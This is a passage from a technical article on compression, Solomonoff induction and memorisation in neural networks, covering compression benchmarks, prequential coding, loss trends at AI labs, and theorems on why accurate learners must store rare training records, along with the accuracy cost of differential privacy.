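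Predicting data can also require abilities that generating them doesn't. Finzi and colleagues generated sequences from a table of probabilities and hid part of the table from the network. The network learned to use the visible part and to estimate the hidden part from the sequence so far, although the program that generated the data never estimates anything. A large amount of information in a network's weights therefore doesn't by itself show memorisation, because some of it may be general knowledge that a faster predictor wouldn't need.

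### The case that language models approximate Solomonoff induction

Some researchers think that language models approximate Solomonoff induction, within their limits. If so, a model should tend to learn a short rule rather than a list of the rule's results, and to restore deleted facts that follow simply from the rest of the data.

In *Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction*, Young and Witbrock (2024) hypothesise that transformers, the network design behind most large language models, approximate Solomonoff induction. They cite proofs that transformers can imitate any Turing machine, though these proofs usually assume numbers of unlimited precision, which real networks don't have. They also cite evidence that untrained networks already contain small subnetworks that perform well when trained alone. They think training picks out these subnetworks much as Solomonoff's predictor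 gives more weight to successful programs. These findings suggest that suitable programs may be available, but they don't show that training favours short ones.

Young and Witbrock also report evidence against the hypothesis. In earlier experiments, transformers generalised well on tasks that need only a fixed amount of memory and less well on tasks that need more. The transformers that Grau-Moya and colleagues trained on the output of random programs often did worse than any other design on sequences longer than those in training, possibly because of how they encoded positions. Young and Witbrock therefore suggest a weaker alternative, that a transformer averages over simpler machines with a fixed number of internal states.

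Young has since pointed out that plain Solomonoff induction doesn't describe training very well. The ideal predictor reads one long sequence, whereas a language model learns from a collection of separate documents. Joining the documents can add information that none of them contains, such as an alphabetical order. Young's hierarchical version starts with weights on many universal machines and adjusts them after each document. Its total excess code length never exceeds a constant that depends on the true source, so the average excess per document falls towards zero. But this predictor is as uncomputable as the original.

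Wan and Mei (2025) claim to have proved the connection in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*. For any text x, they build a family of programs, each consisting of a trained model, the compressed code for x under that model, the number of decoding steps, and a random seed for continuing the text. Adding up the prior weights of these programs gives a computable quantity M̄(x). It cannot exceed Solomonoff's M(x), which counts all programs, including these. As the model's loss on x falls, the code for x gets shorter and M̄(x) rises. Predictions based on M̄ also roughly match the model's own next-token probabilities.

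The first step is sound, but nothing in the argument limits the distance between M̄(x) and M(x). Wan and Mei's later version explicitly assumes that the two are close. The same construction would work with a crude predictor that only counted pairs of letters, and better counting would also raise its M̄(x). Wan and Mei treat the model's weights as part of the universal machine, so the billions of bits in the weights add nothing to the length of any program.

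Wan and Mei also tested a practical prediction. They compared prompts containing examples where the model gave the right answer a low probability with prompts containing examples where it gave the right answer a high probability. The low-probability examples led to higher accuracy in all twelve comparisons, by 0.1 to 13.5 percentage points. Choosing such examples may be useful in practice, but many other theories of learning would also predict that a model gains more from harder examples.

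The forum post *Proof idea* (2025) offers a more promising reason why networks might favour short programs. If a few layers of a network simulate a universal machine and some of its other weights store a program for that machine, the remaining weights can take any value without affecting the output. A program that fixes 300 eight-bit weights leaves ten more weights free than one that fixes 310, so it corresponds to 2^80 times as many settings of the whole network. Someone who picked all the weights at random would be that much more likely to get the shorter program, with no deliberate preference for simplicity.

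The post combines this with Bayesian learning, which considers every setting of the weights and gives more credit to those that predict the data well. It argues that Bayesian learning on such a network amounts to Solomonoff induction over programs with limited length, time and memory. This would predict about as well as any program within those limits, apart from a fixed amount of extra error. The post sets out six steps towards a proof. Its author expected several to follow from known results and later reported proof sketches for most of them.

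A commenter who works on the theory of Bayesian learning in networks raised Sterkenburg's point about starting weights, and objected that program length matters only if someone builds it into those weights. The author replied that the counting argument shows the network's architecture builds it in. They eventually agreed that a program's length gives only an upper limit on how precisely the weights must be set, because a network may have easier ways to compute something than simulating a universal machine.

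Gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment that trains real networks, also differs from Bayesian learning. The post calls it a "cheap bargain bin approximation" of Bayesian learning and says it fails on some problems that Bayesian learning can solve. One is the parity problem, where the answer depends on whether an unknown subset of the input bits contains an odd number of ones. The argument about weight space could therefore be correct and still poorly describe what trained models do.

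*Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (Chedid, 2026) identifies assumptions under which attention, the transformer operation that combines information from earlier tokens, computes a Bayesian average. This doesn't guarantee good predictions, because the average may leave out information that the next token depends on, or the rest of the network may use the average badly.

### The case against, and how to test it

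Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, base their argument on the training objective. The expected next-token loss equals the entropy of the training data's source plus a measure of how far the model's probabilities differ from the source's. A model can reduce only the second part, which reaches zero when the two sets of probabilities match exactly. The formula doesn't list programs or give short ones more weight. More computation brings the model closer to the source's probabilities but doesn't change the target.

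This part is a mathematical identity, and it shows that Solomonoff induction doesn't follow from the loss alone. Zenil and colleagues accept that a network could still learn something similar. The preference for short programs would then have to come from the architecture, the choice of data or the training process. The forum post attributes this preference to the architecture, so the two positions are compatible.

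Zenil and colleagues also argue that good compression is weak evidence for Solomonoff induction. Any good general predictor must compress data that contain regularities, but a simple file compressor that only looks for repeated strings can compress such data too. In one experiment, they gave several predictors the first 16 bits of sequences from 48 short rules and tested them on the next 64. A statistical compressor had a far lower loss than a small transformer, 0.81 against 6.89, yet both got about 54% of the 64 bits right. Another predictor had a list of 11,250 rules that included the true ones, and it got 75% right by averaging equally over all the rules that fitted the data. Giving shorter programs more weight reduced this to 65%. The advantage came from having a list of candidate rules, and preferring short programs didn't add to it.

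They then tested 26 language models on streams of the digits 0, 1 and 2. They compared each model's code length with that of a simple counting rule, which estimates each digit's probability from how often it has appeared so far. A mixture that gives this rule a weight of one tenth needs at most log₂ 10, or 3.32, more bits than the rule. After 24 digits, every model exceeded this limit on its worst stream. The best model needed 4.5 extra bits and the median model 36.5.

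But the 3.32 bits are a much stricter limit than Solomonoff's theorem sets. The ideal predictor would weight the counting rule by the length of its program, so if the program were 100 bits long, the theorem would allow about 100 extra bits. A gap that never stopped growing would be better evidence against the hypothesis. In runs of 256 digits, the gap levelled off at about 7 to 13 bits for the three models closest to the limit, but it kept growing for three others. The test also left out any probability that a model gave to tokens other than the three digits, which was as much as 83% in one case. This makes it hard to tell how much the results reflect the models' method of prediction and how much they reflect the unusual format.

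Zenil and colleagues recommend a better test, which would use sequences that have similar surface statistics but come from programs of different lengths. A model that approximates Solomonoff induction should do better on sequences from shorter programs, while one that relies on surface statistics should do about equally well on all of them. An efficient learner would have to be able to find the programs, because every efficient predictor fails on pseudorandom output. Tasks that need increasing amounts of memory could test Young and Witbrock's weaker alternative. To test the forum post's argument, researchers could train many small networks on the same data and check whether gradient descent finds each solution about as often as expected from its share of weight space.

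## How well trained networks compress data

Anyone with a trained network can measure how many bits it needs to encode a file. It is harder to work out why the encoding is short, because the network could be using regularities in the file or text stored in its weights. To distinguish these, an experimenter has to add the size of the weights to the size of the encoded file, or test the network on data it cannot have stored.

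### A language model that compresses photographs

Delétang and colleagues compared ordinary compressors with language models on three one-gigabyte files: the first billion bytes of English Wikipedia, patches of greyscale photographs, and recordings of people reading books aloud. The largest model was Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter Google DeepMind model trained on web pages, books and computer code. Because the models could take in only short passages, the team cut the files into chunks of 2,048 bytes, and the models encoded each chunk independently. Each image chunk was a patch of 32 by 64 pixels, at one byte per pixel.

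The table gives compressed sizes as percentages of the original. Gzip and LZMA2 (the compressor in 7-Zip) had an advantage because they worked on whole files.

| Compressor | Wikipedia | Photographs | Speech | Wikipedia, counting weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 | 32.3 |
| LZMA2 | 23.0 | 57.9 | 29.9 | 23.0 |
| Small transformer, 3.2 million parameters | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 | 17.7 |
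| Llama 2, 7 billion | 8.9 | 53.4 | 23.1 | 1,408.9 |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 | 14,008.3 |

Chinchilla shrank the photographs to 48.0% of their size, while PNG, a format designed for images, managed 58.5%. On speech it reached 21.0%, against 30.3% for the audio format FLAC. (The paper's abstract gives even lower figures for Chinchilla, 43.4% and 16.4%.)

These two results are better evidence of generalisation than the Wikipedia result. Chinchilla's training data included Wikipedia, so stored passages may explain part of the 8.3%. But the training data probably contained no photographs or recordings, so Chinchilla had to find the patterns in each chunk as it went along, such as the similar brightness of neighbouring pixels. Delétang and colleagues confirmed that the compression rate generally improved over the course of a chunk, although the weights stayed the same. Researchers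 call this in-context learning.

The small transformer had trained only on the first tenth of the Wikipedia file. It compressed the whole file well but more than doubled the size of the photographs and the speech. It had learned how Wikipedia text usually continues, which made it worse at predicting pixels than if it had learned nothing.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) later reported larger gains in *Lossless data compression by large models*. Using different networks for different media, they compressed images, audio and video to about half the size that JPEG XL, FLAC and H.264 achieved, and text to about a third of the size that zpaq achieved. They conclude that the better a model understands data, the better it compresses them. The reported file sizes exclude the networks' weights, which the receiver needs to decode the files.

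### Counting the weights

Delétang and colleagues counted the weights as part of the compressed size, using a two-part code whose first part was the model. At two bytes per weight, Chinchilla's weights took up 140 gigabytes, which made the "compressed" version of the one-gigabyte file 140 times as large as the original. The small transformer's weights took up only 6.4 megabytes, and it had the best result in the table.

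Researchers disagree about whether to count the weights in the total compressed size, as *Information Compression in the AI Era* (2024) notes. The answer depends on the purpose. Two people who both have Chinchilla can send each other files compressed with it without sending the weights, so they can leave the weights out of the total. But someone measuring how much structure a network has found in its training data has to count them.

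The weights take up a fixed amount of space, while the savings from compression grow with the amount of data. On Wikipedia, Chinchilla's code was shorter than LZMA2's by 14.7% of the original size. If that rate held for any amount of text, Chinchilla would make up for its 140 gigabytes of weights after about 950 gigabytes of text. Delétang and colleagues could not test models on that scale, so they varied the size of their small transformers. For each amount of data, they found a best size, beyond which extra weights added more bits than they saved. This best size grew with the amount of data.

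The size of the weights also limits how much of the saving can come from stored records. A record that occurs once saves at most about as many bits as it takes up in the weights, whereas a rule can save many times its own length. The small transformer's code for Wikipedia was 60 megabytes shorter than LZMA2's, but its weights could hold only 6.4 megabytes, so most of the saving must have come from regularities in the text.

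The same reasoning applies to large models and their training data. Morris and colleagues give the example of a model with 8 billion parameters and about 7 terabytes of training text. At two bytes per parameter, its weights take up 16 gigabytes. Suppose LZMA2 shrank the training text to 23% of its size, as it did with Wikipedia, and the model shrank it to 15%. The model would then save 560 gigabytes more than LZMA2. Memorising passages that occur once could account for at most 16 gigabytes of that, or less than 3%. Passages that occur thousands of times, such as famous song lyrics, are an exception because one stored copy saves bits at every occurrence, but such repetition is itself a regularity of the training data.

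Two bytes per weight is a rough estimate of the space needed to describe a trained network. When Delétang and colleagues ran gzip on the weights of a transformer with 38 million parameters, the file shrank only to 92.2% of its size. This doesn't prove that the weights were full of useful information, because training starts from random weights, and gzip can't shrink random numbers either. Many different settings of the weights can also give nearly the same predictions, so specifying one setting exactly takes more bits than necessary.

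### Charging for each item before training on it

Prequential coding avoids having to encode the network's weights. The sender and the receiver start with the same training script, including the seed for the network's random starting weights. The sender encodes the first item of data with the untrained network, and the receiver decodes it with an identical copy. Both then train their copies on that item in the same way, so the copies stay identical. The sender encodes the second item with the updated network, and they continue like this to the end of the data. The receiver finishes with all the data and a trained network.

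If p_t is the network after it has trained on the first t items, the total length of the code is:

L = length of the training script + Σ −log₂ p_{t−1}(x_t)

The code length of each item x_t depends on the probability the network gave it before training on it. The total code length is the area under the loss curve, if the curve records each item's loss before the network learns from it. *Towards Optimal Learning of Language Models* (2024) uses this connection to treat the whole training process as lossless compression, in which a smaller area means a higher compression ratio. Finzi and colleagues' simpler estimate of epiplexity uses only the part of the area above the final loss.

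In the file of squares and phone numbers, a network that learned the rule after 50 squares would need about 520 bits to encode those 50 and almost none for the other 950. (A real network would need far more examples to learn the rule.) It would need about 3,320 bits for the 100 random phone numbers, however many weights it had. Further passes over the file could bring its training loss close to zero, but they would not shorten the prequential code, because the receiver already has the data. Storing a phone number shortens the code only if the number appears again later.

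Memorising a record that occurs once therefore doesn't shorten a prequential code. Slow learning does lengthen it, so a long code may reflect an inefficient training method as well as a lack of structure in the data. The order of the data can also change the code's length. Delétang and colleagues didn't use prequential coding for their large models because the sender and the receiver would both have had to carry out the whole training run. They cite Blier and Ollivier, who found in 2018 that prequential coding compresses better than a two-part code when a network has far more weights than its data seem to justify.

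The method also works well in practice. Fabrice Bellard's program NNCP trains a neural network on a file while compressing it. According to *An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning* (2026), a version of NNCP and a version of CMIX are the top two entries in the Large Text Compression Benchmark, which uses the same billion bytes of Wikipedia.

### Training on programs and writing them

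Nobody knows how short the best possible code for ordinary text is. Grau-Moya and colleagues avoided this problem by training networks of several kinds and sizes on the output of random programs. The supply of new programs was practically endless, so memorising individual sequences would have helped a network very little. The length of the program that generated a sequence also gave them an upper limit on the code length that Solomonoff's ideal predictor would need for it.

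Larger networks predicted the programs' output better, and some of what they learned carried over to other kinds of sequences. On a simpler family of random sources, where the best possible predictions can be computed, the best networks were nearly optimal. But the transformers had trouble with sequences longer than those in training. This suggests that they had learned something narrower than the programs, which work at any length.

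*The KoLMogorov Test* (2025) looks for missed regularities more directly, by giving a language model a sequence and asking for the shortest program that prints it. A computer runs the program and checks that its output matches the sequence exactly. For the list of squares, a model that finds the rule can answer with the 33-character program, while one that misses it has to copy out thousands of digits. The difference in length shows how much the model missed.

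The test used real data (text, audio and DNA) and artificial sequences generated by random programs. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, both leading models in 2024, did poorly on both kinds of sequence. Models trained specifically for the task compressed the artificial sequences better than earlier methods, but most of that improvement did not carry over to real data. These scores are now mainly of historical interest, because models have since become far better at writing code.

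A network can score poorly on this test and still have a low loss. It may predict text well by using millions of slight statistical tendencies that nobody could write down as a short program. Real recordings also contain noise, which a program that reproduces them exactly has to include digit by digit. The test is therefore most informative for sequences known to have a short program.

### What a network discards

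The codes so far are lossless, so the receiver gets back every bit. In *Learning is Forgetting*, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) argue that a language model is better understood as a lossy compressor, which keeps only the information that helps with its task. They studied representations, the numbers a network computes internally as it reads a text.

The information bottleneck is a standard for judging how well a network compresses its data. Let X be the text so far, Y what comes next, and T the network's representation of X. The mutual information I(X;T) is the number of bits of information T contains about X, and I(T;Y) is the number it contains about Y. A good representation has a low I(X;T) for its level of I(T;Y), and the theory sets a lower limit on I(X;T) at each level. For instance, "The capital of France is" and "France has its capital in" should be followed by the same word,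 so a representation could ignore the difference in wording without losing anything needed for that prediction.

Conklin and colleagues found that pretraining brings models close to this limit. Among models with published weights, those whose compression was closer to optimal tended to do better on a wide range of benchmarks. These results suggest that networks learn to discard much of the detail in their training data.

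A network can discard irrelevant details of its input and still hold individual training records in its weights. When a prompt leads up to a phone number that occurred in training, the network has to predict the digits. Information about them is therefore relevant to the task, and training can favour keeping it even when the compression is lossy.

### Faster progress since early 2026

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) describes pretraining as training a compressor and proposes that developers compare their models by perplexity. The post gives OpenAI's results since GPT-3.5 as log-perplexity, which is the ordinary next-token loss with natural logarithms (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). Dividing it by 0.693 converts it to bits.

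OpenAI measured this loss on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, scored 0.761 and an unreleased model 0.732, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). In bits per token, the loss fell from 1.43 for GPT-3.5 to 1.06 for the unreleased model.

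Most of this improvement is recent. For the evaluation organisation METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's released models in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times faster. METR's range for the speed-up is roughly four to ten times, according to 机器之心.

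Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens each take more bits to encode, even when the total for the file stays the same, and OpenAI may not have corrected for this. But the change came long before 2026, so it cannot explain the recent acceleration. The researcher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that the held-out sample was small.

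Anthropic's figures make an artefact less likely. In response to Pachocki, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. According to 机器之心, the loss fell from 0.313 for the first Claude model in March 2023 to 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, or by about 0.018 a year. Between April and November 2026 it fell from 0.250 to 0.225, counting an unreleased model, or by about 0.043 a year. The two companies' losses are not directly comparable, but both curves became steeper.

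The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, shows no acceleration as large as the one in OpenAI's loss. One reason is that loss does not measure the effect of reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for good results on practice tasks. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower pretraining loss than its reasoning model o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but also a lower score on Anthropic's version of the index (137 against 149).

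Another possible reason is that a reasoning model can write out intermediate steps before it answers, while loss measures how well the network predicts each token without those steps. METR hypothesises in a research note that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). If this is right, a model's loss may understate the regularities it can find when it has time to work them out.

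### Missed regularities and hidden records

A network can't have stored held-out text, so a low loss on that text is strong evidence that the network has captured many regularities, but not that it has captured all of them. If OpenAI's figures are comparable over time, its latest model encodes the same code in 26% fewer bits than GPT-3.5, so GPT-3.5 had missed regularities that would have shortened its encoding by at least that much.

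Nobody knows how much of the remaining 1.06 bits per token is also avoidable. Some of it must be noise, such as randomly generated identifiers. But no program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every file, and if modern cryptography is secure, there are regularities that no efficient predictor can find. If a better model reaches a lower loss, we learn that the earlier model missed something, but we can't conclude that there is nothing left to find just because the loss has stopped falling.

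Testing on held-out text doesn't rule out storage completely either. Programmers copy functions from one file to another, and the same licence notice can appear at the top of thousands of files. A network that has stored one copy from its training data will predict another copy almost perfectly, even in a new file. OpenAI could estimate this effect by sorting its held-out code by overlap with the training data. If the loss had fallen just as fast on the code with the least overlap, storage would be an unlikely explanation for the acceleration.

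The average loss over many tokens reveals almost nothing about a particular record. If a held-out sample of a million tokens contains one random phone number that also occurred in the training data, a network that had stored the number would need about 33 fewer bits to encode it. This would lower the average loss by only 0.00003 bits per token, a difference that would almost certainly disappear when the loss is rounded to three decimals.

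## Proofs that accurate prediction can require memorising

Several theorems show that even the best possible learner may have to store many records that each occur only once in its training data, including some that will never be useful. This is because storing such a record helps with new text only if the same details turn up again. Some do, but the learner cannot identify in advance which ones will.

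### Rare subgroups and the cost of ignoring them

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) tries to explain why image classifiers typically label 95–100% of their training images correctly even when they get only 50–80% of new images right. To label the training images this accurately, classifiers must have stored the labels of many odd or mislabelled images, which is a mistake according to older theories of learning.

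Feldman's model divides the data into many subgroups, such as photographs of one species of bird from one angle, and all members of a subgroup have the same label. A few subgroups are common and a great many are rare, a pattern called a long tail. The learner receives n records and rough information about how the frequencies are spread, but not about which subgroups are common. A subgroup that appears once among the n records might make up around 1/n of all data, in which case new examples will arrive fairly often, or so little that no further example ever arrives.

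The label memorisation of a record compares training with and without it, as Zhang and colleagues' measure does for text:

mem = Pr(correct label after training with the record) − Pr(correct label after training without it)

If networks label a photograph correctly 95% of the time when they trained on it and 15% of the time when they didn't, the photograph's memorisation score is 0.8, the difference between the two rates.

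Feldman proves that every learning algorithm satisfies this bound:

expected error ≥ lowest possible error + τ₁ × (expected number of single records it gets wrong)

A single record here is the only one from its subgroup in the training data, and τ₁ is the expected share of all data that belongs to such a subgroup:

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

In this formula, α is the share of a randomly chosen subgroup. The chance that the subgroup appears exactly once among n records is nα(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹, so τ₁ is an average of α weighted by that chance.

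One of Feldman's examples has only two kinds of subgroup. Suppose that 500 common subgroups each make up a thousandth of the data, that 500,000 rare ones each make up a millionth, and that a coin flip decides whether each subgroup's label is yes or no. In a training set of 1,000 records, about 184 common subgroups and about 500 rare ones will then appear exactly once. The 184 common subgroups account for 18.4% of all future data, so guessing their labels instead of storing them loses 9.2 percentage points of accuracy. The 500 rare ones account for 0.05%, so storing their labels gains only 0.025 points. Because the two kinds of record look alike, a learner has to store all 684 labels to gain the 9.2 points, even though nearly three-quarters of those labels add almost no accuracy.

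Real frequencies often follow something like Zipf's law, under which the k-th most common item has a share proportional to 1/k. For 50,000 such subgroups and 50,000 records, τ₁ is about 0.47/n, and about 17% of the records are the only ones from their subgroups. With ten possible labels, the lowest possible error is about 15%, and a learner that doesn't fit these single records adds about 7 percentage points to it. Each single record accounts for only about 0.001 percentage points of that increase (0.47/50,000). By this estimate, a company could remove any one of them with almost no loss of accuracy, but removing all of them would raise the error by about 7 points.

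The result depends on many subgroups having shares near 1/n. If every subgroup is much more common or much rarer than that, a predictor can ignore the single records and lose almost no accuracy.

The labels must also be hard to predict from the rest of the data, because a learner doesn't need to memorise a label it can work out from other records. Independent labels meet this condition. Feldman points out that labels from a pseudorandom function do too, since an efficient learner has to store them as if they were random.

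Errors in the data get stored for the same reason. If a subgroup has only one record, and that record's label is more likely to be right than any other label, a predictor does best by storing it, though some labels stored this way will be wrong. In a subgroup with many records, a wrong label can be detected by comparing it with the others.

Later experiments by Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang support the theory. In three standard image collections, they found pairs of unusual, similar-looking images, one in the training set and one in the test set. Removing the training image made networks much less accurate on the paired test image and had no significant effect on the others.

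### Storing whole records, including the noise

A label is only a few bits long. Brown, Bun and colleagues (2021), in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, prove that an accurate learner may have to hold most of the other details of a record too. Let X be a training set of n records with d bits each, P the source they came from, and M the trained model. The conditional mutual information is

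I(X;M|P) = H(X|P) − H(X|M,P)

H(X|P) is the average number of bits that someone who knows the source needs to describe the training set. H(X|M,P) is the number they still need when they also have the model. The difference is the amount the model has memorised, much as Morris and colleagues measure it.

The theorem is that, for some simple tasks, every learner whose error is close enough to the lowest possible has I(X;M|P) = Ω(nd). Ω(nd) means "at least in proportion to nd", so the model must hold at least a fixed fraction of the training set, however large n and d are. The need to memorise comes entirely from uncertainty about the source, because a learner that already knew the source could write down the best predictor without using the data, and I(X;M|P) would be zero.

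The first task is a simplified form of language modelling. Each of n equally common subgroups has its own reference string of d random bits. Each record contains the subgroup's name and the first part of its string, up to a random point, with random errors in some of the bits. The learner must later predict the next bit of a new copy that ends at a different point. About 37% of the subgroups appear exactly once in the training data, so the learner has only one faulty copy of each of their strings. Because it can't tell which bits are wrong and may be tested on any position, it has to keep the whole copy, including the errors.

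For the proof, Brown and colleagues recast the task as a game. Alice sees the training record and sends Bob a message, which stands for the model. Bob sees the beginning of a new copy and must predict the next bit. Alice doesn't know where Bob's copy ends, so her message must help him at every position. If it lets him recover her bits with a 1% error rate, he has at most 0.08 bits of uncertainty left about each one, so the message must carry at least 92% of the information in her string.

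Suppose there are 1,000 subgroups, 1,000 records and 1,000 bits in each reference string, and that 11% of the copied bits are wrong. About 368 records will be the only one from their subgroup. They average 500 bits each, or 184,000 bits in total. Someone who knew all the reference strings would still need half a bit per position, or 92,000 bits, to record where the errors are. After a correction for the names of the subgroups, the theorem implies that an optimal learner must hold at least 82,000 bits about these records, nearly all of it noise.

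The second task is closer to image classification. Strings in the same cluster have the same bits at a few fixed positions, and their other bits are random. The learner is given labelled strings and has to name the cluster of a new one. If strings have 10,000 bits and 400 fixed positions, two from the same cluster agree in about 5,200 places, while two unrelated strings agree in about 5,000, with a standard deviation of 50. The difference is four standard deviations, enough to pick out the right cluster from several hundred. If the learner kept only a tenth of each string, the averages would be 520 and 500, with a standard deviation of 16, and it would often choose the wrong cluster. Because the learner isn't given the 400 fixed positions, it has to keep thousands of bits, about 96% of them irrelevant.

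For the first task, a learner that approaches the lowest possible error must store almost all the information in its single records. For the second, Brown and colleagues proved only that it must store a constant fraction of that information, though they conjecture that the stronger result also holds.

These theorems count the bits in a model but don't show that anyone could extract them in a reasonable time. Brown and colleagues tested extraction on synthetic cluster data. They trained simple classifiers and neural networks, then searched for the inputs that the trained model assigned most confidently to a given cluster. On average, this recovered more than 97% of the bits in the single records. However, these were small models built for a task in which memorising was unavoidable.

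A more serious limit is the assumption that the subgroups are independent, so that nothing learned about one helps with another. Language doesn't fit this assumption, since someone who has seen a thousand regular French verbs can conjugate the next one from its infinitive. Brown and colleagues believe that weaker versions of their theorem would hold without the assumption, provided that records mix useful and irrelevant details and the learner can't separate them. That seems plausible, but because the theorem as proved excludes information that can be derived from other subgroups, it doesn't show how much of a real text collection a model has to store.

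### How further examples reduce the need

More data can make most of this memorising unnecessary. Suppose the learner in the second task had 20 examples from one cluster. A position with random bits would look fixed only if all 20 examples happened to agree there, a chance of about one in 500,000. The learner could almost certainly identify the 400 fixed positions and store only 20 of them, in about 290 bits. A string from another cluster would match all 20 stored positions about once in a million times. Brown and colleagues show that, in general, a number of examples proportional to log d is enough, and that the resulting models can be exponentially smaller.

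Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025), in *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*, worked out how quickly the need declines between these extremes. The ordinary data processing inequality states that processing data can't add information about anything else. A strong version applies when two things are only loosely related, and it says that some information must be lost. A model can learn about a new example only through the training records, so

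I(model; new example) ≤ ρ × I(model; training records)

where ρ is less than 1 and depends on how closely the new example resembles the training records. To classify new examples with reasonable accuracy, a model needs a certain minimum of information on the left-hand side. If ρ is 1/1,000, the model must hold a thousand times that minimum about its training records. Some of this is legitimate knowledge of the source. A second inequality of the same kind limits that part, and the remainder is what Feldman and colleagues call excess memorisation.

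The bounds below apply to clusters that are just distinct enough for a learner to recognise them from one example. If the clusters are Gaussian (bell-shaped clouds of points in d dimensions), a learner with n examples of a cluster needs about d/n bits of excess memorisation. For Brown and colleagues' clusters with fixed positions, it needs about d/2²ⁿ bits. Going from one example to four divides the requirement by 4 in the first case and by 64 in the second. Simple algorithms come close to both bounds, so the bounds can't be much improved. In a binary version of the Gaussian problem, the requirement almost disappears once n is somewhat larger than the square root of d.

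The Gaussian case makes the theory more relevant to language models. A network represents each piece of text as a point in a high-dimensional space, with similar contexts close together. Clouds of points describe this better than strings with fixed bits do, though real clusters may not have a simple shape. When data come from a mixture of clusters, each cluster's contribution to the total depends on how many examples of it the learner has seen, and the clusters with the fewest examples contribute the most.

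### What a small network leaves out

So far, the learner's model could be any size. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025) study the effect of limiting its size in *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression*. They start from Kolmogorov's structure function, which gives the shortest code for the data at each model size, and apply the idea to a simplified account of language.

In this account, every sentence expresses one of an unlimited supply of facts, in words chosen by a grammar of fixed size. Pan and colleagues generate the facts with a process that statisticians describe as a restaurant with unlimited tables. Each new customer either joins an occupied table, with a probability that rises with the number of people already there, or starts a new one. Each table stands for a cluster of knowledge. A few tables become very crowded while new ones keep opening, much as a few facts appear often and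 most appear rarely. A number α between 0 and 1 controls how often new tables open.

For an ideal learner that has read N sentences, the excess loss per sentence due to grammar shrinks in proportion to 1/N, and the excess loss due to facts in proportion to 1/N^(1−α), ignoring logarithmic factors. If α is 1/2, reading 100 times more text makes the grammar loss 100 times smaller but the fact loss only 10 times smaller. The learner therefore masters grammar early and then learns facts roughly in order of frequency.

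A limit on the model's size has a similar effect. Suppose the model can hold C bits and the k-th most common fact has a probability proportional to k^(−1/α). Each additional bit about a fact reduces the loss on that fact by less than the bit before, and the average loss weights that reduction by the fact's frequency. The best allocation assigns each bit where it lowers the average loss most. Common facts therefore get bits first, and facts beyond a rank roughly proportional to C get none. When α = 1/2, doubling the capacity halves the remaining excess loss.

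Pan and colleagues tested this by training language models of different sizes on facts about invented people, some of whom appeared far more often than others. Small models learned only the most frequent facts. Each model had a frequency threshold below which it gave wrong answers, even about facts it had seen many times. When every person appeared equally often, the loss hardly changed with model size until the models reached a critical size, and then it fell sharply.

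The proof about limited size assumes a compressor that is given the true distribution and allocates its bits perfectly. Ordinary training meets neither condition, but it produced much the same order in these experiments.

Feldman proves that an accurate learner must store rare records, and Pan and colleagues find that small models drop them. The two results are consistent because Feldman's theorem gives the accuracy that a small model loses by dropping them. Both suggest that a large model learns grammar and common facts first, and that these take up relatively little of its weights because each rule or fact applies to many sentences. As a model grows, more and more of its further improvement has to come from rare, independent information, which is also where private details tend to be. Brown and colleagues remark that the records a learner must memorise are unique examples from small groups,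 which are the most likely to be sensitive.

### The accuracy cost of differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that no single record has much influence on the outcome of training. For any two training sets that differ in one record, the probability of any outcome with one set must be at most e^ε times its probability with the other, plus δ. Smaller values of ε and δ give stronger protection. Engineers usually achieve this by adding random noise during training.

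Such a guarantee limits memorisation directly. Suppose the label of a single record is equally likely to be any of ten. Feldman proves that a private learner gives the right label with probability at most e^ε/10 + δ. With ε = 1 and a negligible δ, that limit is 27%, whereas a learner without the guarantee could store the label and always be right. The limit holds for any private algorithm, even one that protects only the labels.

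Feldman calculates the resulting loss of accuracy for ten labels and Zipf frequencies. The figures below assume an ε of about 1.8, at which the learner can get at most 60% of such labels right.

| Subgroups | Training records | Lowest possible error | Added error from privacy, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 50,000 | 1.8% | 1.5 points |
| 5,000 | 10,000 | 11.3% | 3.5 points |
| 25,000 | 50,000 | 10.7% | 3.1 points |

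The first two rows could describe the two populations in one dataset, a majority with 50,000 records and a minority with 10,000. Both receive the same protection, but the minority loses more than twice as much accuracy, because more of its subgroups appear only once or not at all. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found the same kind of disparity in experiments on networks trained with differential privacy.

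Feldman also cites results from 2017 on two collections of digit images. Private training reached 98% accuracy on one, compared with 99.2% for the same model without privacy, and 82.7% on the other, compared with 92.8%. Better methods can narrow such a gap, but the theorem implies that some of it will remain if the data have a long tail.

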